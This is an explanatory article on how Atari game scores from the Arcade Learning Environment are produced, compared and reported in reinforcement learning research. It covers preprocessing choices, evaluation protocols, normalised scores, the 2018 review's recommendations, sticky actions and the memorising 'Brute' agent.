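# How the Arcade Learning Environment is used to compare AI agents, and how its results should be reported

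## How an Atari score is produced

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software that lets a computer program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Researchers use it to test reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. In a typical paper, they train a new program on several dozen of the games, report a score for each, and compare the scores with those in earlier papers. This comparison assumes that the scores all measure the same thing, but producing a score involves many choices, and those choices differ between papers.

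In reinforcement learning the learning program goes by the name of *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the environment supplies an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is simply a number. Nobody ever tells the agent which action was best, as Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, point out. It has only the rewards to go by, and a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The quantity to maximise is the discounted return,

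G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*.

### The console and the software

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built the ALE on top of Stella, an existing open-source emulator (a program that imitates the console's hardware). The console had 128 bytes of memory and a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a palette of 128 colours. It produces 60 screen images, or *frames*, a second. In 2012 the emulator could already run at up to 6,000 frames a second, which makes it practical to give an agent weeks of playing time. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, so nine in all, and a single button doubles that to 18 actions. Many games respond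 to fewer. In Breakout, where the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, only left, right and fire have any effect. Including the option of doing nothing, the minimal action set has four actions, as Farebrother and Castro (2024) explain in *CALE*, which introduces a version of the ALE with a continuous joystick.

An emulator doesn't provide rewards, so the ALE adds a layer, written separately for each game, that reads the score and detects when the game has ended. The reward is normally the change in score since the previous frame. An *episode* is one playthrough, from a reset to game over or to a time limit. Games such as Tennis need the limit because an agent could play forever by never serving.

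Bellemare and colleagues chose old video games because they wanted to measure general competence. They thought a handful of adjustable toy problems could not do this, because researchers end up fitting their methods to the problems. They wanted a test suite varied enough to support a claim of generality, with problems that were each interesting enough to represent something an agent might meet in practice, and that someone independent had written, to avoid experimenter bias. The console's library of more than 500 games, written to entertain people, fits that description rather well. The score is a less perfect measure of competence. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observe in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game. They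 kept the score as their measure because it was already in common use.

### From one decision to one score

Almost no agent plays the games exactly as the ALE provides them. Most of the usual modifications come from DQN (Deep Q-Network), an agent that DeepMind introduced in 2013 and extended in 2015. DQN is a neural network that takes screen images as input and estimates the discounted return that would follow each available action. A single decision in Breakout shows what the modifications do.

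When the agent picks an action such as "left", the environment repeats it for four frames before accepting another. This is called *frame skip*, and it means the agent makes 15 decisions a second instead of 60. Each decision is one *agent step*. Frame skip was used largely to save computation. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) explain in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that running the emulator for a frame takes much less computation than having the network choose an action, so a skip of *k* frames lets the agent play roughly *k* times as many games in the same time. Frame skip also makes the learning problem simpler.

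Some Atari games draw certain objects only on every other frame and rely on the slow fade of a 1970s television screen to hide the flicker. With frame skip, a program that looks at every fourth frame can miss these objects altogether. In Space Invaders, the lasers became invisible at a skip of four, so Mnih and colleagues used a skip of three for that game alone. The 2015 version of DQN uses a more general fix called *frame pooling*. It keeps the larger value of each pixel across two successive frames, so an object drawn in either frame remains visible. In current software, these are the last two of the four skipped frames.

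Next, the software converts the image to greyscale and rescales it to 84 by 84 pixels, which reduces it from 33,600 pixels to 7,056. One such image shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so the agent receives the latest four images together, a technique called *frame stacking*. If the last sixteen frames are numbered 1 to 16, the four images come from frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16. Half of the frames never reach the network, and the stack spans about a quarter of a second. *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q Networks on Atari 2600 Games* (2016), a tutorial, justifies discarding frames on the grounds that four consecutive ones would reveal little about motion, especially after the images are shrunk.

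After this processing, the agent receives a stack of four small grey images. These show less than the full state of the environment, which textbook reinforcement learning assumes the agent observes. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers should describe the ALE as a partially observed problem. As evidence, the paper reports experiments on five games in which DQN's results changed considerably with the number of frames skipped or stacked.

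When the ball breaks a brick and the score rises, DQN receives a clipped version of the increase during training. *Reward clipping* replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaves zero unchanged. Point scales vary enormously between games, and clipping lets DQN use the same learning rate for all of them. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. In Castro's example, a reward of 1,000 looks the same as a reward of 1. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier handled the differences in scale by dividing each reward by the size of the first non-zero reward in the game.

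Clipping and discounting apply only to training. The published score is the plain sum of the game's own points. DQN uses a discount of γ = 0.99 per agent step, so during training a point 100 decisions away, or less than seven seconds of play, counts for 0.37 of an immediate point. Researchers accept this difference between training and reporting because, according to Machado and colleagues, agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum.

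Eventually the agent misses the ball and loses a life. In the original ALE experiments, the episode continued until the game was over. In DQN, a training episode ends when the agent loses a life (*life-loss termination*), which is meant to teach it to avoid losing lives, but an evaluation episode continues until the game is over. The episode's score is the total points collected by the end of the game.

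The console had no source of randomness, so the same actions after a reset always produce the same game, and an agent could in principle do well by memorising a sequence of button presses. To counter this, DQN episodes begin with a *no-op start*, a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the agent presses nothing. A later remedy, *sticky actions*, makes the emulator repeat the previous action at random moments during play.

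### Two protocols

A published score is an average over many episodes, and it depends on which copy of the agent played them. A *run*, or *seed*, is one complete training of an agent from a new random start. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the agent saved at one point in a run. A *hyperparameter* is a setting of the learning algorithm that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights.

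Bellemare and colleagues were particularly worried about hyperparameters, so they applied to games the old machine learning rule against testing a method on the data used to develop it. They tuned their methods on Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For testing, they started with the 381 Atari games then listed on Wikipedia, kept the 123 that had their own page, a single-player mode and a few other necessary properties, and drew 50 at random. Ideally, a researcher would run the finished agent on the test games once and change nothing afterwards. The separation proved useful in the first set of results, where DISCO, a method that tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the test games.

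The agents in that study used Sarsa(λ), an older learning rule, with hand-designed features of the screen or memory. A later version, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, estimates an action's value as a weighted sum of hand-designed features. It reaches scores comparable to DQN's in several games without a neural network.

DQN's 2015 protocol became the template for much later work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the protocol in detail and uses it to test a modified DQN. The agent trains from scratch on each of 49 games separately, with the same network design and hyperparameters. Training lasts 50 million agent steps and pauses after every million for an evaluation. The best policy across these evaluations counts as the result of the run, so the reported result comes from the best of about fifty checkpoints. Using a single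 set of hyperparameters guards against tailoring the method to particular games. Van Hasselt and colleagues argued that the games differ too much in looks and mechanics for tuning alone to feasibly overfit them.

| | Bellemare and colleagues | DQN, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 5 for tuning, 50 for testing | 49 |
| Frames per decision | 5 | 4 |
| Training on each game | 5,000 episodes | 200 million frames |
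| Start of an evaluation episode | directly after reset | up to 30 no-op steps |
| Longest evaluation episode | 18,000 frames (5 minutes) | 18,000 frames (5 minutes) |
| Agent that plays the evaluation | the agent at the end of training | the best checkpoint |
| Evaluation | 500 episodes in each of 30 runs | 30 episodes |

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat the earlier learning methods on 43 of its 49 games. The two columns show how much else had changed by then besides the learning algorithm. Van Hasselt and colleagues later added eight games, making the set of 57 now often treated as the full benchmark (Atari 57).

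Rainbow, an agent by Hessel and colleagues, combines DQN with six improvements that other papers had proposed separately, such as replaying the most instructive experiences more often. It keeps DQN's grey images, frame skip of four, stack of four frames, reward clipping and life-loss termination, and its reported scores also come from the best checkpoint. But its episodes can last up to 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, compared with five minutes for DQN. The longer limit allows higher scores in games where points keep coming as long as the player survives.

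### Points as a percentage of a human score

Raw points mean little across games. A good score in Pong is 20 and a good score in Atlantis runs to hundreds of thousands. Most papers therefore convert each score to a *human-normalised score*, a scale on which random play is 0% and a reference human player is 100%:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

For Breakout, van Hasselt and colleagues print a random score of 1.6 and a human score of 27.9. An agent that scores 400 then comes out at

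100 × (400 − 1.6) / (27.9 − 1.6) = 100 × 398.4 / 26.3 ≈ 1,515%.

The same paper also gives another pair of references for this game, 1.7 and 31.8, which turn a score of 400 into 1,323%. Both pairs are correct, but they are for different tests. The lower human score is for tests with *human starts*, in which the agent takes over from a position in a human expert's game and only the points scored from then on count. The higher one is for tests with no-op starts. DQN's no-op score of 401.2 is 1,327% with the matching pair. The same score can therefore give percentages nearly 200 percentage points apart, so a percentage is ambiguous without its references.

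The formula also gives odd results when the random and human reference scores are close together. In Double Dunk, with human starts, random play scores −16.0 and the human −14.4, so each extra point in the game adds 62.5 percentage points to the result. In Video Pinball, the printed human score (about 15,641) is lower than the random one (20,452), which makes the denominator negative. The formula would therefore give an agent with 148,884 points a score of about −2,670%. The published table instead lists +2,669.6%, the result of dividing by the absolute value of the difference.

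### Frames, steps and hours

Papers state training budgets in frames, agent steps or playing time. At the usual skip of four,

- 200 million frames are 50 million agent steps. At 60 frames a second they last 3.33 million seconds, or about 38.6 days of uninterrupted play. (Castro gives "around 38 hours", a slip for days.)
- 100,000 agent steps are 400,000 frames, or about 1 hour and 51 minutes. This is the allowance in Atari 100k, a benchmark for agents that learn from little experience.

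The larger budget is 500 times the smaller. Game time also differs from computing time. Van Hasselt and colleagues took about a week on one graphics processor to run the 38.6 days of game time. Hessel and colleagues used the same units to show how much faster Rainbow learns than DQN. Rainbow's median score over 57 games matched DQN's best after 7 million frames, or about 32 hours of play.

The word "step" is ambiguous. Farebrother and Castro describe the same allowance as 100,000 "agent interactions" and 400,000 "environment steps", so a reader who confuses the two kinds of step misjudges the budget by a factor of four.

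### The choices behind a score

Anyone who reports an Atari score has settled at least the following, on purpose or by accepting the defaults of the software:

- the games, and which of them served for tuning
- all 18 actions or the minimal action set
- the number of frames skipped and stacked, and whether to pool
- what the agent receives as reward during training
- whether a lost life ends a training episode
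- how randomness enters, if it does
- the length of training, and the unit that measures it
- the time limit on an evaluation episode
- the checkpoint that plays the evaluation, and for how many episodes
- the number of runs
- the human and random reference scores, and the way of averaging over games

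## The 2018 review of evaluation protocols

By 2017 hundreds of papers had used the ALE, and researchers had made the choices listed above in many different ways. Machado and colleagues decided that the benchmark needed a "check-up". Their review circulated in 2017 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. Three of its six authors, Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling, had helped to create the ALE.

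For most of the practices it covers, the review cites a few papers that follow the practice and a few that do something else. It doesn't count how many papers followed each one, so it shows that well-known papers used incompatible protocols, but not how common each protocol was. In a blog post, *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain*, yobibyte (2017) went through seven prominent papers and had the impression that almost every one had its own approach to evaluation.

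Machado and colleagues describe five points on which papers diverged:

- Some researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, others only when the game is over.
- Some choose hyperparameters on a separate set of games, some use the whole suite, and some tune for each game individually.
- Some measure training in episodes and others in frames, and papers are inconsistent about reporting frame skip.
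- Some report how the agent plays after training, some report its best checkpoint, and some summarise the whole of training in one number.
- Some leave the games fully deterministic, while others add randomness through no-op starts, starting positions from human play or a random frame skip.

Each of these differences may be harmless by itself, but they cause problems when researchers compare scores from different protocols as if they were alike. The reviewers say this happens frequently, partly because rerunning old agents takes so much computing time. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that a single run of 200 million frames still takes 2 to 3.5 days on a graphics processor. At that rate, retraining one older agent five times on each of 57 games would take between 570 and about 1,000 processor-days, while copying its scores from an old table takes a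 few minutes.

### Measuring how much an agent has trained

In the original ALE experiments, Bellemare and colleagues trained every agent for 5,000 episodes on each game. This can give agents unequal amounts of training, because episode length varies between games and better players survive longer in many of them. Suppose one agent usually loses after about 30 seconds and another lasts until the five-minute limit. After 5,000 episodes, the first has seen about 9 million frames and the second 90 million. An agent that learns a good policy early therefore gets more practice than its rivals, which can widen its lead. Machado and colleagues point out that the final scores then exaggerate the difference between the two learning methods.

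A fixed number of frames removes this advantage, and it became the more common measure after DQN. The limit can fall in the middle of an episode. The DQN team stopped training immediately when this happened, but the reviewers prefer to let the last episode finish, since scores are calculated over whole episodes and the extra frames are usually negligible.

Frame skip matters more. In 200 million frames, an agent with a skip of five makes 40 million decisions, compared with 50 million at the usual skip of four. If every agent had a budget of 50 million decisions instead, this one would get 250 million frames, or 48 days of game time rather than 39. The reviewers consider the choice of how often to act part of the algorithm, so they want the budget to include skipped frames. They counted frames this way in their own experiments, so their DQN, with a skip of five, made a fifth fewer decisions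 than the original DQN did in the same number of frames.

A frame budget controls how much experience an agent gets but not how much computation it uses, so two agents can see the same 200 million frames and update their networks at different rates. DQN updates its network after every four decisions, whereas Deep Double Q-learning (DDQL), the agent that Nagarajan and colleagues introduce, does so after every eight. When they doubled DDQL's update rate on 11 games, its overall score fell, so more computation per frame isn't always an advantage.

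### Four ways to report a score

A paper that covers only a few games can include the learning curves, which plot score against training time. Readers can then see how fast the agent learned, how high it scored and whether it maintained that score. Sixty curves are hard to display, let alone compare, so researchers usually reduce each one to a number. Machado and colleagues compare four ways of doing this.

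The original ALE experiments used *evaluation after learning*. In this method, the researcher trains the agent for a fixed period, switches learning off and averages the score over a batch of new episodes. The result doesn't show how quickly the agent learned. An agent could play terribly throughout training while trying things out, then switch to its best behaviour for the test. The review calls this an interesting problem, but says a reinforcement learning agent should normally keep improving as it gains experience.

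A separate test doesn't necessarily show the agent playing without random moves, either. DQN-type agents choose a random action with a small probability, ε, to explore during training, and researchers often leave some of this randomness on for the test. In the papers that yobibyte read, ε during evaluation was 0.05 for DQN, 0.01 for a tuned version of its successor Double DQN and 0.001 for a later agent. Agents that make a few random moves tend to score better in the ALE. Nagarajan and colleagues use Breakout to explain why. After losing a life, the player must press fire to launch the next ball, and an agent that always prefers some other action will wait until the time limit unless it happens to press fire at random.

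*Evaluation of the best checkpoint* comes from DQN's 2015 protocol. It has the same drawbacks, and its score also doesn't show whether the agent kept performing as well after that checkpoint.

*The area under the learning curve*, which Stadie, Levine and Abbeel proposed in 2015, is in effect the average performance over all of training. Brief spikes have little effect on it, but an agent that performs well for a long time and then collapses still gets a high value. An erratic learner can therefore get the same value as one that improved steadily.

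The 2018 review recommends measuring *performance during training*, which is the agent's average score over the last *k* episodes it played while still learning. Researchers compute this average at the end of training, and preferably at several earlier points, without running a separate test. In the review's experiments, *k* is 100 and the average is computed at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

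The reviewers' main example is Centipede, a shooting game. They compare DQN with the older Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features (Sarsa from here on). The averages over all runs are as follows:

| Centipede | 10 million frames | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 8,227 | 12,968 | 15,600 | 1,189 |
| DQN | 3,075 | 2,280 | 2,555 | 2,839 |

Sarsa climbs to a score that DQN never approaches, and then loses more than nine-tenths of it. DQN also slips, by about a quarter between 10 and 50 million frames, but it recovers most of the loss. Which of the two is the better agent depends on the measure:

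| Measure, calculated from the four averages | Sarsa | DQN | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four | 15,600 | 3,075 | Sarsa, by a factor of 5.1 |
| Average level from 10 to 200 million frames | about 10,400 | about 2,600 | Sarsa, by a factor of 4 |
| Last 100 episodes of training | 1,189 | 2,839 | DQN, by a factor of 2.4 |

The middle row joins the four points with straight lines. This is crude because the table doesn't show when Sarsa's score collapsed. Even if it collapsed immediately after 100 million frames, Sarsa's average score would still be about 2.5 times DQN's.

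The example shows that the choice of measure can reverse a result, but it doesn't prove that the measure in the last row is the right one. Someone who only wants a program that plays Centipede well can keep Sarsa's copy from 100 million frames and discard the later ones, so for that purpose it is sensible to report the best checkpoint. The reviewers prefer the measure in the last row because they want agents that keep learning indefinitely, and for such agents a collapse is a serious failure.

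The review's measure also depends on when training stops. If the experiment had ended at 100 million frames, Sarsa would have been ahead by a factor of six over the last 100 episodes. This is a good reason to report results at several points in training, since no single point describes the learning curve. Scores from training episodes also reflect whatever exploration the agent is doing at the time. The reviewers set DQN's exploration rate to 0.01 for this reason, so the decision about what to report affected how the agent trained.

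### Why the best of many evaluations is too high

Best-checkpoint scores also tend to overstate the agent's true average. Each evaluation averages a limited number of episodes, so its result is somewhat above or below the true average, and a researcher who takes the highest of many results tends to pick one that is above it. Machado and colleagues mention this bias without calculating its size, but a simple case gives a rough idea of how large it can be.

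Take an agent that has stopped improving and whose true average score stays at 100. Suppose that each evaluation gives a result with a standard deviation of 10 around that value, and that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The expected value of the highest of *n* evaluations is then

expected best = 100 + 10 × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For a single evaluation mₙ is 0 and the expected result is 100, as it should be. For 10 evaluations mₙ is 1.54, which gives about 115. For 50, or one per million agent steps in a run of 200 million frames, it is 2.249, which gives about 122. For 200, or one every 250,000 steps, it is 2.746, and the expected best is about 127. The agent has not improved at all in the meantime.

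Two identical agents can therefore differ by five points because one research group evaluated more often. The protocol also inflates the scores of erratic agents more, without showing that they are erratic. With a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the expected best of 50 evaluations is about 145 instead of 122. Additional training runs don't reduce this bias, because each run contributes its own inflated maximum to the average. Running four times as many episodes per evaluation halves both the standard deviation and the bias.

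In a real training run the score usually climbs first, so early evaluations have little chance of being the highest and the bias is smaller than this calculation suggests. To remove the bias, the researcher evaluates the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes and reports only the second result. In the example, this brings the expected score back to 100. The reviewers credit Wang and colleagues with doing this in 2016. yobibyte notes that the paper on DQfD, an agent that learns partly from human demonstrations, instead reported the best window of 3 million steps in each run, so it used the same episodes to select the result and to measure it.

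Testing the best checkpoint again removes the luck from the measurement, but the new score still describes only that checkpoint. In Centipede, a second test of the copy of Sarsa saved at 100 million frames would presumably give a score close to 15,600 again, and the reader still wouldn't learn about the collapse.

### The recommendations

Machado and colleagues ask researchers to do the following:

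- End episodes only when the game is over, and don't use the number of lives left as a signal.
- Choose hyperparameters on one set of games and test the agent on others.
- Fix the length of training in frames, count the skipped ones, and let the last episode finish.
- Report the average score of the last episodes during training, at the end and at several earlier points.
- Switch on sticky actions.

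"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" also encourages researchers to list every parameter, and to publish complete learning curves so that others can compare results after any amount of training without rerunning the agent.

### Sixty games at four points in training

The reviewers ran DQN and Sarsa on 60 games under these rules to give later papers results to compare with. Both agents had all 18 actions, a frame skip of five and sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25, and no episode lasted longer than five minutes. Sarsa had 24 runs on each game, but DQN had only 5 because it needs graphics processors and takes more computation to train. That was still more than the single run behind the original DQN results.

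| Number of games out of 60 | DQN (5 runs) | Sarsa (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the four scores comes at 200 million frames | 35 | 50 |
| Significantly better at 200 million than at 100 million | 18 | 22 |
| Significantly worse at 200 million than at 100 million | 0 | 3 |

In 25 of the 60 games, DQN's average was higher at some earlier point than at the end. Not all of these are real declines. If DQN had stopped changing after 50 million frames, the highest of its last three averages would by chance be the one at 200 million frames in about 20 games. The observed number was 35, which is more than we would expect from no change but fewer than we would expect from steady progress. In 42 games, the test detected no improvement over the second half of training, which lasted more than 19 days of game time.

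The scores at earlier reporting points also show that Sarsa learns much faster than DQN. At 10 million frames, DQN beat Sarsa in fewer than a fifth of the games. By 100 million it had caught up, and overall each agent was better in the same number of games. A reader who saw only the final scores would conclude that the two methods are about equally good and miss the difference in speed.

Sarsa's three significant declines were in Carnival, Centipede and Wizard of Wor. The reviewers saw both agents' performance drop sharply only in Centipede, so they concluded that such drops depend on the algorithm, not the game.

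The absence of significant declines for DQN is weaker evidence than it looks, and the reviewers warn that five runs may be too few to detect real differences. Breakout illustrates the problem. Between 100 and 200 million frames DQN's average there fell from 57.9 to 35.1, with standard deviations between runs of 14.6 and 22.6. The reviewers used Welch's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the scatter between runs. For these numbers,

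t = (57.9 − 35.1) / √((14.6² + 22.6²) / 5) ≈ 1.9

and with five runs *t* has to reach about 2.4 to count as significant at the usual 5% level. With 24 runs and the same scatter, *t* would be about 4.2, far above the threshold. A drop of nearly 40% therefore goes down as "no significant decrease" largely because DQN had so few runs.

The test also covers only the second half of training, so the review's count understates the evidence of unstable learning in the printed scores. DQN's Breakout score was 75.1 at 50 million frames. It had already fallen by the halfway point, and by the end of training it had lost more than half its value. Comparing the scores at 50 million frames and at the end gives a *t* of about 3.9, which is significant even with five runs, though a comparison chosen after looking at the table deserves some caution. Sarsa's Tutankham score dropped from 152.7 to 88.9 between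 50 and 100 million frames, too early to be counted among Sarsa's three declines.

### Uptake since 2018

Three years later, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used the ALE as a cautionary example for machine learning in general in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They argue that a method can look superior for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as a good fit with the tasks in fashion. They discuss the ALE under the heading "rigging the lottery", arguing that when a field has no settled protocol, researchers can end up choosing experimental setups that suit their methods, possibly without realising it.

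Their list of inconsistencies overlaps heavily with the 2018 list and adds a few items. Some papers tested 49 games and others 57. Some evaluated the agent every 200,000 frames and others every million, which affects the size of the bias if a paper reports its best evaluation. Some gave average scores without a measure of their spread.

However, the section is of little use as evidence of whether researchers adopted the recommendations, because all the ALE experiments that Dehghani and colleagues cite as examples date from 2013 to 2017, before the recommendations could have had much effect. They also wrongly say that Bellemare and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on the entire suite of games, when that study used separate games for tuning and testing.

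Two recent papers show what following the recommendations looks like. Nagarajan and colleagues built DDQL to reduce DQN's habit of overestimating how well its actions will turn out. It learns two sets of estimates and uses each to correct the other. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, present Wayfarer, an agent that discovers reusable skills, such as moving right and climbing down a ladder, and can choose a whole skill in place of a single joystick action. Both papers use sticky actions and all 18 actions, and neither lets the agent use the loss of a life as a training signal. On other points they depart from the 2018 benchmark and from each other:

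| | 2018 benchmark | DDQL | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 60 | 57 | 10 |
| Frame skip | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Longest episode | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Separate evaluation | none | after every 250,000 steps of training | none |
| Reported score | last 100 training episodes | last three evaluations | final 10% of training |
| Runs per game | 5 or 24 | 5 | 5 |

DDQL's scores do not come from selecting the best checkpoint, even though each run contains 200 evaluations. Nagarajan and colleagues note that papers often choose the best checkpoint and evaluate it again, and that this should give higher scores than their own method. Each evaluation lasts 125,000 steps, so together they add 100 million frames of play to the 200 million frames of training. Wayfarer avoids this extra play by using training episodes, as the reviewers had proposed, but over a much wider window. It uses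 the final 10% of training, which covers 20 million frames, while the reviewers' hundred episodes of at most five minutes cover no more than 1.8 million.

The two papers can also be used to check how much the choice of measure matters outside Centipede. DDQL beats Double DQN in 47 of 57 games by the area under the learning curve and in 48 by the printed scores from the last three evaluations, so the two measures give almost the same result. Wayfarer's comparison depends more on the measure. When Lintunen and Machado switched from the final 10% of training to the area under the curve, two older agents, Rainbow and IQN, swapped places in the ranking. Wayfarer also gained on DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly from imagined experience, and matched or beat it on every summary measure. The choice of measure can therefore change the order of closely matched agents, though a large and consistent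 advantage may remain.

Machado is an author of both papers, so they are weak evidence of what other groups do. Nagarajan and colleagues write that in most research with sticky actions, the agent still gets only the minimal action set for each game, which should make the problem easier. They don't say how many papers they looked at. Neither Dehghani and colleagues nor Lintunen and Machado count how many papers follow each recommendation.

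Reusing old scores also keeps old protocols in use. Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer under the 2018 settings but took the results for DQN, Rainbow and IQN from DQN Zoo, a public collection of agents and scores from Google DeepMind. Those agents had minimal action sets, no-op starts without sticky actions, and information about lives. Lintunen and Machado disclose the mismatch in an appendix and say that it may favour the older agents. If so, the comparison if anything understates Wayfarer's lead, but it can't separate the effect of the new agent from that of the settings.

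## Agents that memorise action sequences, and sticky actions

The last of the 2018 recommendations is to switch on sticky actions, because the original ALE is deterministic. An agent can repeat one good sequence of button presses and get the same score each time while ignoring the screen. Researchers call a fixed sequence like this an *open-loop* policy, and a policy that responds to the game a *closed-loop* policy. Scores from a deterministic game don't show which of the two an agent has learned.

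Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that game programmers often made up for the console's lack of randomness with a short routine that generated a random-looking sequence of numbers, each computed from the last. The first number was fixed in the cartridge, so the sequence was always the same. But the game advanced through it by one number per frame, even on the title screen, and human players wait there for varying lengths of time, so play began at different points in the sequence. Other games used the player's actions as a source of randomness. Neither method produces any variation when a program starts on the same frame every time and presses the same buttons. The ALE contains code to guarantee an identical start, because a reset can otherwise leave different values in the console's timers and memory.

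### The Brute

In a 2015 update of their original paper, Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Brute, an agent designed to exploit this determinism as directly as possible. Machado and colleagues describe it in full. The Brute stores its experience as a tree whose root is the start of an episode. Each node represents a *history*, the complete list of actions and observations since the reset. For every action the Brute has tried at a node, it records the reward and the node that came next. One try is enough because the result is always the same. The Brute uses observations only to tell histories apart, so it never has to work out what a screen shows.

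Each action *a* at each history *h* has a value, which is the largest number of points that the Brute knows it can collect from there to the end of the episode:

q̂(h, a) = r + max q̂(h′, b)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *h′* is the resulting history, and the maximum is over all actions *b* available at *h′*. Actions the Brute has never tried have a value of minus infinity. The value is a lower bound on what is possible, because the Brute has already seen a path that achieves it and there may be better ones.

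An episode then goes as follows:

1. At each node, the Brute takes the action with the highest value, and chooses at random if several are tied.
2. Very occasionally, it takes a random action instead. By the formula in the review's parameter list, the probability is about 0.7% at a new node and falls to 0.07% after a thousand visits. (Another formula in the same appendix gives rates roughly ten times as high.)
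3. If the random action leads to a new node, all the actions there are equally unknown, so the Brute plays at random until the episode ends.
4. After the episode, it works back from the last step to the first and updates the values along the path.

Suppose the first episode, which is entirely random, earns 300 points. In the second, the Brute repeats the same actions until it has 200 points, when a random action takes it off the path. It plays at random from there and happens to earn another 250. The old path earned only 100 more from that point, so the new action now has the higher value, and the best known total rises to 450. The next episode follows the new path. If the random ending had earned only 50 points, the Brute would have gone back to the old path. It improves by keeping random endings that happen to score well, which it can repeat exactly if the game is deterministic.

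This is a crude way to play, but it beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games. It did less well when Machado and colleagues tested it under their own protocol, with 50 million frames of training on each of five games. The Brute scored higher than both DQN and Sarsa in Asterix and Space Invaders, and lower than both in Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it averaged 1.1 points against about 32 for the other two. The player scores only when the chicken reaches the far side, which random play hardly ever achieves, so the Brute probably found very few successful sequences to repeat.

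### Which kinds of noise stop memorisation

Hausknecht and Stone looked for a kind of randomness that would impair agents that memorise without affecting other agents. They used two agents from earlier work with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks by selecting and varying the most successful ones. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on fully deterministic games, and randomized-NEAT had evolved on the same games with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each frame. Randomized-NEAT scored lower than memorizing-NEAT in deterministic games but coped better with noise.

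Hausknecht and Stone tested both agents on 61 games with three kinds of noise. A random wait of 0 to 499 frames at the start changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way, but it also considerably lowered randomized-NEAT's scores. Random actions during play drastically reduced memorizing-NEAT's scores even at a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the usual rate in evaluations at the time. Randomly repeating the last action hurt memorizing-NEAT just as much and had very little effect on randomized-NEAT, so they preferred this method.

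The experiment ranks the three kinds of noise by their effect but doesn't reliably estimate how large those effects are, because each result comes from a single evaluation of the 61 games, with scores standardised and pooled. Randomized-NEAT had also evolved with small disturbances during play and always from the same start, which may partly explain why random starts lowered its scores so much. Hausknecht later co-wrote the 2018 review, which made random repetition of actions a standard setting.

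### How sticky actions work

At every frame, the emulator either accepts the action that the agent has chosen or repeats the one it executed in the previous frame. If *aₜ* is the agent's choice at frame *t* and *Aₜ* is the action that the emulator executes, then

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς
Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

The number ς is the *stickiness*, and its usual value is 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the same action, stickiness makes no difference. When the agent changes its action, the new one may start late. The probability of a delay of exactly *k* frames is ςᵏ(1 − ς), which at the usual stickiness gives:

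| Start of the new action | Probability |
|---|---|
| immediately | 75% |
| 1 frame late | 18.75% |
| 2 frames late | 4.69% |
| 3 frames late | 1.17% |
| 4 or more frames late | 0.39% |

The mean delay is ς/(1 − ς), which at ς = 0.25 is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds. The 2018 review mistakenly swaps ς and 1 − ς in the formula for the probability of a k-frame delay, giving it as (1 − ς)ᵏς. By that formula, a new action would start immediately only 25% of the time and the mean delay would be three frames. This contradicts the review's explanation that a stickiness of 0.25 means a 25% chance that the desired action does not happen right away.

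With a frame skip of four, the bottom row of the table means that the agent loses a new action for its whole four-frame window about once in 256 changes of action. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond The Rainbow* that their agent BTR, which adds six further improvements to Rainbow, changes its preferred action at 36.6% of its steps in the shooting game Phoenix. At 15 decisions a second, BTR would lose a whole action about every 47 seconds.

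These numbers assume that the emulator makes a new random draw at every frame. With one draw per decision instead, the agent would lose a quarter of its new actions for the full window, 64 times as many. A paper should therefore report both the stickiness value and whether it applies per frame or per decision.

Short delays ruin a memorised sequence because their effects accumulate. The chance that every action in a sequence starts on time is 0.75ⁿ, where *n* is the number of times the action changes. For 10 changes this is 5.6%, and for 100 it is about 3 in 10 trillion. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late move, but the Brute reaches a node it has never seen and starts choosing actions at random.

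### The Brute with and without sticky actions

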